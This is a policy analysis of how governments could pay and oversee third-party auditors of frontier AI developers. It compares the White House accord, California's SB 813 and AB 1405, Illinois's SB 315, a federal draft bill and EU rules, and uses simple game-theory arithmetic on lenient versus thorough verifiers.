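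*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could reward private regulators for being careful. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. *Bounty incentives* pay a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. *Vigilant incentives* pay every regulator except those the government finds to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

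Bounties can fail because developers adapt to how closely verifiers check them. Suppose a thorough check costs a verifier 3 more per client than a lax one, and the government pays a bounty of 10 for each unsafe developer caught. Developers behave safely under a thorough verifier, so it catches nobody and earns no bounties. They cut corners under a lax verifier, which catches 20% of them and earns an average of 2 per client in bounties. After costs, the lax verifier therefore makes 5 more per client than the thorough one, and a larger bounty would widen the gap.

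Now suppose the government pays every verifier 10 per client, but withholds the payment if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the verifier missed. The thorough verifier keeps 10 and spends 3. The lax verifier misses 80% of its unsafe clients, so it loses 8*d* on average, where *d* is the government's chance of discovering a missed case. The thorough verifier earns more if 8*d* is more than 3, which means the government must discover more than 37.5% of missed cases.

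The government can make up for weaker checks by paying verifiers more. If it rechecks only a fifth of their work, as Gujarat did with its pollution readings, it must pay about 19 per client. But if developers can choose their verifier and would pay a lax one 8 more, the government must pay about 69. Assigning verifiers to developers would bring the payment back to 19.

Bova and colleagues warn that governments could easily choose the wrong incentives. Their remedy also depends on the government finding out what verifiers missed. To do so before a catastrophe reveals it, the government needs staff who can repeat some of the tests.

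### Five designs compared

None of the current American designs rewards verifiers in this way, and all of them let developers choose their own.

| Design | Who is covered | Who picks the verifier | What is checked | Penalty | Legal protection gained | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | The company | Internal safety controls, with details left open | None announced | None | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
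| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developers and users of AI that volunteer, and firms that audit compliance with state law | The client | Risks of an AI system, or controls needed to comply with state law | Verifiers can lose their approval or registration | An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it | Approval criteria due by 1 January 2028, registration compulsory from 2029 |
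| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The developer | Compliance with the law's safety duties, and internal controls | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | None | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | The developer, from a list of federally licensed verifiers | Compliance, and whether the developer's safeguards are adequate | Referral to the US Attorney General | A three-year override of state AI laws | None, as it is a draft |
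| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Their providers | The provider, though the EU's AI Office can appoint its own experts | Compliance and serious risks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Following the code of practice helps to show compliance | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power, undergo outside assessment and have an independent board committee review their progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White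 House announced no way to enforce it.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

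The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company can meet the December commitment by signing a contract. Because the accord does not define who counts as an auditor, an appointment will mean more if the company also publishes the auditor's name, the scope of the audit, the access it has agreed to give and the date of the report.

The administration has a separate voluntary arrangement for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the president to publish the framework for these reviews. Without the framework, outsiders cannot judge what it means for a model to have been reviewed.

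### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill. The table lists the main changes made between February 2025, when the bill was introduced, and 9 September 2026, when the governor signed it.

| Version | Who sets the rules | What approved bodies do | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | Private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" | Certify AI systems | A legal presumption in favour of certified developers |
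| June 2026 | A new seven-member state commission | Judge whether a system substantially exceeds legal minimums | Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability |
| July 2026 amendments | The commission, with changes to its membership | The same | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed law | An existing state agency, which sets criteria for verifiers | Assess the risks of AI systems | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

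LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes how the bill's early version might have protected developers in lawsuits over certified models. Such protection gives developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme but makes it harder for victims to win compensation. Whether it improves safety depends on how strict the verifier's requirements are.

In the earlier example, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm from an accident spends $35 million on safety and leaves a 0.5% chance of an accident. Suppose a certificate halves the share of the harm it has to pay for. The developer would then be willing to spend up to about $73 million on safety to qualify, and spending that much would cut the chance of an accident to 0.23%. But if a lenient verifier required only $10 million in safety spending, the developer would spend only that, and the chance would rise to 0.82%. A liability shield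 is therefore most dangerous when developers can choose among competing verifiers.

By June 2026 the bill no longer included the shield, but the bill still divided opinion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for lawmakers, quotes both sides. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the idea of a permanent commission that could keep standards up to date. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, and that the bill did not make clear whether the commission's standards would be advice or regulation.

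Under the signed law, which has no commission, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for approving independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that will assess AI systems. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The state Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and the final one by 37 to 0. The compromise won broader support partly by dropping the state-written safety standards that some supporters had valued most.

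The law's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to hire an IVO to develop or use an AI system. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fees cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, for example over conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity or misleading reports. It has until 1 January 2028 to write these rules, so the first IVOs may start work after that date.

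Developers get little direct legal benefit from taking part. Evidence of an audit could help a company argue in court that it took care, but a victim could still win by showing that the audit missed an obvious danger or that the company ignored the audit's findings. Customers and insurers may therefore matter more to the scheme's success than the courts.

### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day, regulates the auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must create a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered firms may not sell or carry out audits that check a company's controls for complying with California's AI laws. The public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer it to the Attorney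 General.

Before passing the bill, lawmakers weakened one of its independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law, according to its summary, bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ended, unless another conflict-of-interest rule applied. The shorter ban also leaves more of the few available experts free to change jobs.

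Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the new rules because California's accountancy board already regulates them. However, experience auditing accounts does not qualify anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. He signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

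The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers frontier developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. From 2028 they must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted safety documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies.

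Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the outcome. The law does not specify whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts, counts as a financial interest. The audit report, signed by a lead auditor, must describe the auditor's methods, name the staff involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and assess whether senior staff have the power to put the safety framework into practice. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

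Because a developer writes its own framework, an auditor can find that it has "substantially complied" without finding that its models are safe. If the developer weakens the framework, the law requires it only to publish the change with a justification within 30 days. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist for frontier AI. The criteria California is writing could help fill this gap, because Illinois does not license auditors itself.

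The penalties are small. A developer that skips its first audit risks at most $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit to cost. The maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, so repeated refusal can cost more than such an audit. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over violations, but the law leaves private citizens' existing legal rights intact, so a clean audit gives the developer no immunity.

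*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* describes amendments that responded to concerns from Anthropic, Republican state senators and others. The amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, protected companies' proprietary information and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. The extra year may prevent some bad audits, since few people are qualified to do good ones yet.

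### The federal draft and the European inspector

In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act*, which Trahan's office has published. Section 112 is the American design closest to a regulatory market. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and each large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year. The IVO would check compliance and also judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, so a company could not pass just by following weak rules it had written for itself.

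The Center would receive the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General or another federal agency. It could also suspend or revoke an IVO's licence. These powers would let it punish careless verifiers, although developers would still choose which IVO to hire.

The EU relies more on a public authority. Its code of practice asks providers of the most capable models to use independent evaluators in many cases. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and Europe appointed 60 such experts in June (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. A provider that chose a lenient evaluator could therefore still face an inspector it did not choose, although the AI Office cannot examine everything closely.

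### The case for self-policing

Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" that AI companies already do and argued that their models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. Vice President JD Vance also favours working with the companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Complexity makes outside checks harder, but it is also a reason to use specialists. METR's researchers learned a lot about OpenAI's agents in six days because the company gave them records and access to staff. Trump expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misuse AI, but those agencies would mostly act after an attack. They are also poorly placed to discover that a company's own tests are inadequate.

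A better argument for the accord is its speed. Its signatories are supposed to have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, and the companies can change the arrangements without waiting for a legislature. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

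The companies kept some of their earlier voluntary pledges, but most signatories of the 2024 Seoul pledge did not fully meet its deadline. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Mandatory audits would address part of this criticism, because a company could not drop them when a rival pulled ahead.

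Pascal's critics could reply that binding rules may lock in bad tests, as Bryan and Teodoridis think early nuclear rules locked in one type of reactor. A law can reduce this danger by requiring audits but letting a regulator update the methods. SB 813 requires California's agency to revise its criteria as technology and best practice change.

### Why some developers want to be audited

In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties, covering risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill.

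A company that already pays for careful testing gains if its rivals must do the same. It may also gain if the rules keep new competitors out, so support from large companies does not prove that a rule is good for the public. The Illinois threshold reduces the risk of keeping new competitors out because it exempts small companies. A $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but would cost 10% for a start-up with $10 million, which the law exempts. However, an exempt company could still build a dangerous model.

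Trade associations have been more sceptical. Four of them opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, partly because they considered the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent", with no settled standards or oversight. Similar concerns may explain why California lawmakers dropped audit requirements from several earlier bills, including SB-53. The new California laws address this objection by building the profession before any law makes companies use it. But firms have little reason to train auditors until they know they will have customers, and the Illinois mandate gives them that reason by requiring audits.

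### One audit or fifty

The trade group TechNet opposed SB 813, warning that developers could face conflicting ideas of best practice because other states were developing their own schemes. It cited a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, also fears a patchwork of state AI laws. More states may follow. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

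The main frontier AI laws, in California, New York and Illinois, so far have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI supports similar state laws as a route to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". But the laws still differ in ways that matter for compliance. For example, California allows 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

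If ten states each demanded a separate $1 million audit, a developer would pay $10 million a year. A company with billions in revenue could afford that, but the country might not have enough qualified auditors to audit one developer ten times and still examine the others. States can avoid this duplication by accepting each other's audits. Under SB 813, California's agency must accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, if they also meet California's own requirements. Illinois will let a developer comply through federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, provided that they include independent audits at least as strict as its own.

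Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would remove the patchwork of state laws, but its effect on safety depends on what replaces them. The House draft would put licensed verifiers and two audits a year in their place for at least three years. If Congress overrode the states without requiring audits, little beyond voluntary promises and ordinary lawsuits would constrain developers. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and Levi and colleagues note that his administration also opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that Newsom and Pritzker both blame federal inaction for leaving regulation to the states.

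### How to tell that a scheme is failing

**A bad finding may lead to no action.** Under the White House accord, a company might announce an auditor in December and never publish a conclusion, or its board committee might keep postponing its meeting. In Illinois, an auditor must recommend improvements where it finds material deviations, but the developer has no specific duty to adopt them. If the problems behind one year's recommendations reappear in the next year's report and the Attorney General never acts, the audits are probably not changing much. Heavy redactions would be another bad sign, because even the Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted report.

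If verifiers never fail anyone, they may be too lenient, but this is harder to detect in a market with few developers. Suppose one developer in ten has a serious problem in any given year. Six accurate audits would then find no serious problems 53% of the time, so a clean first year would be little evidence of leniency. Thirty accurate audits would all come back clean only 4% of the time, so after that many a regulator should suspect that the auditors are missing something or that the standard is too low. It could check sooner by repeating some of the tests, or by asking a developer to plant a known flaw and seeing whether the verifier finds it.

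California may struggle to detect lenient verifiers. SB 813 requires IVOs to report each year on their methods, governance and relevant funding, but not on how many clients they failed or what problems they found. The agency could ask for this information when it writes its criteria. Under the federal draft, the Center would see every result, so it could also check whether developers tend to change IVOs after a harsh report.

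**Small firms could be shut out.** Illinois limits its mandate to large developers, but a voluntary scheme like California's can become compulsory in practice if big customers refuse to buy from companies without a certificate. The first sign in California would be small suppliers losing contracts because they cannot afford review by an independent verification organization (IVO), even though the state does not require it.

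High costs could also exclude small auditors. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors shared a $5 million bill equally, each would owe $100,000 in annual fees. A global accounting firm could easily pay that, but a five-person laboratory specialising in biological risks might leave the market. The state could charge fees in proportion to an auditor's revenue, or pay part of the cost itself.
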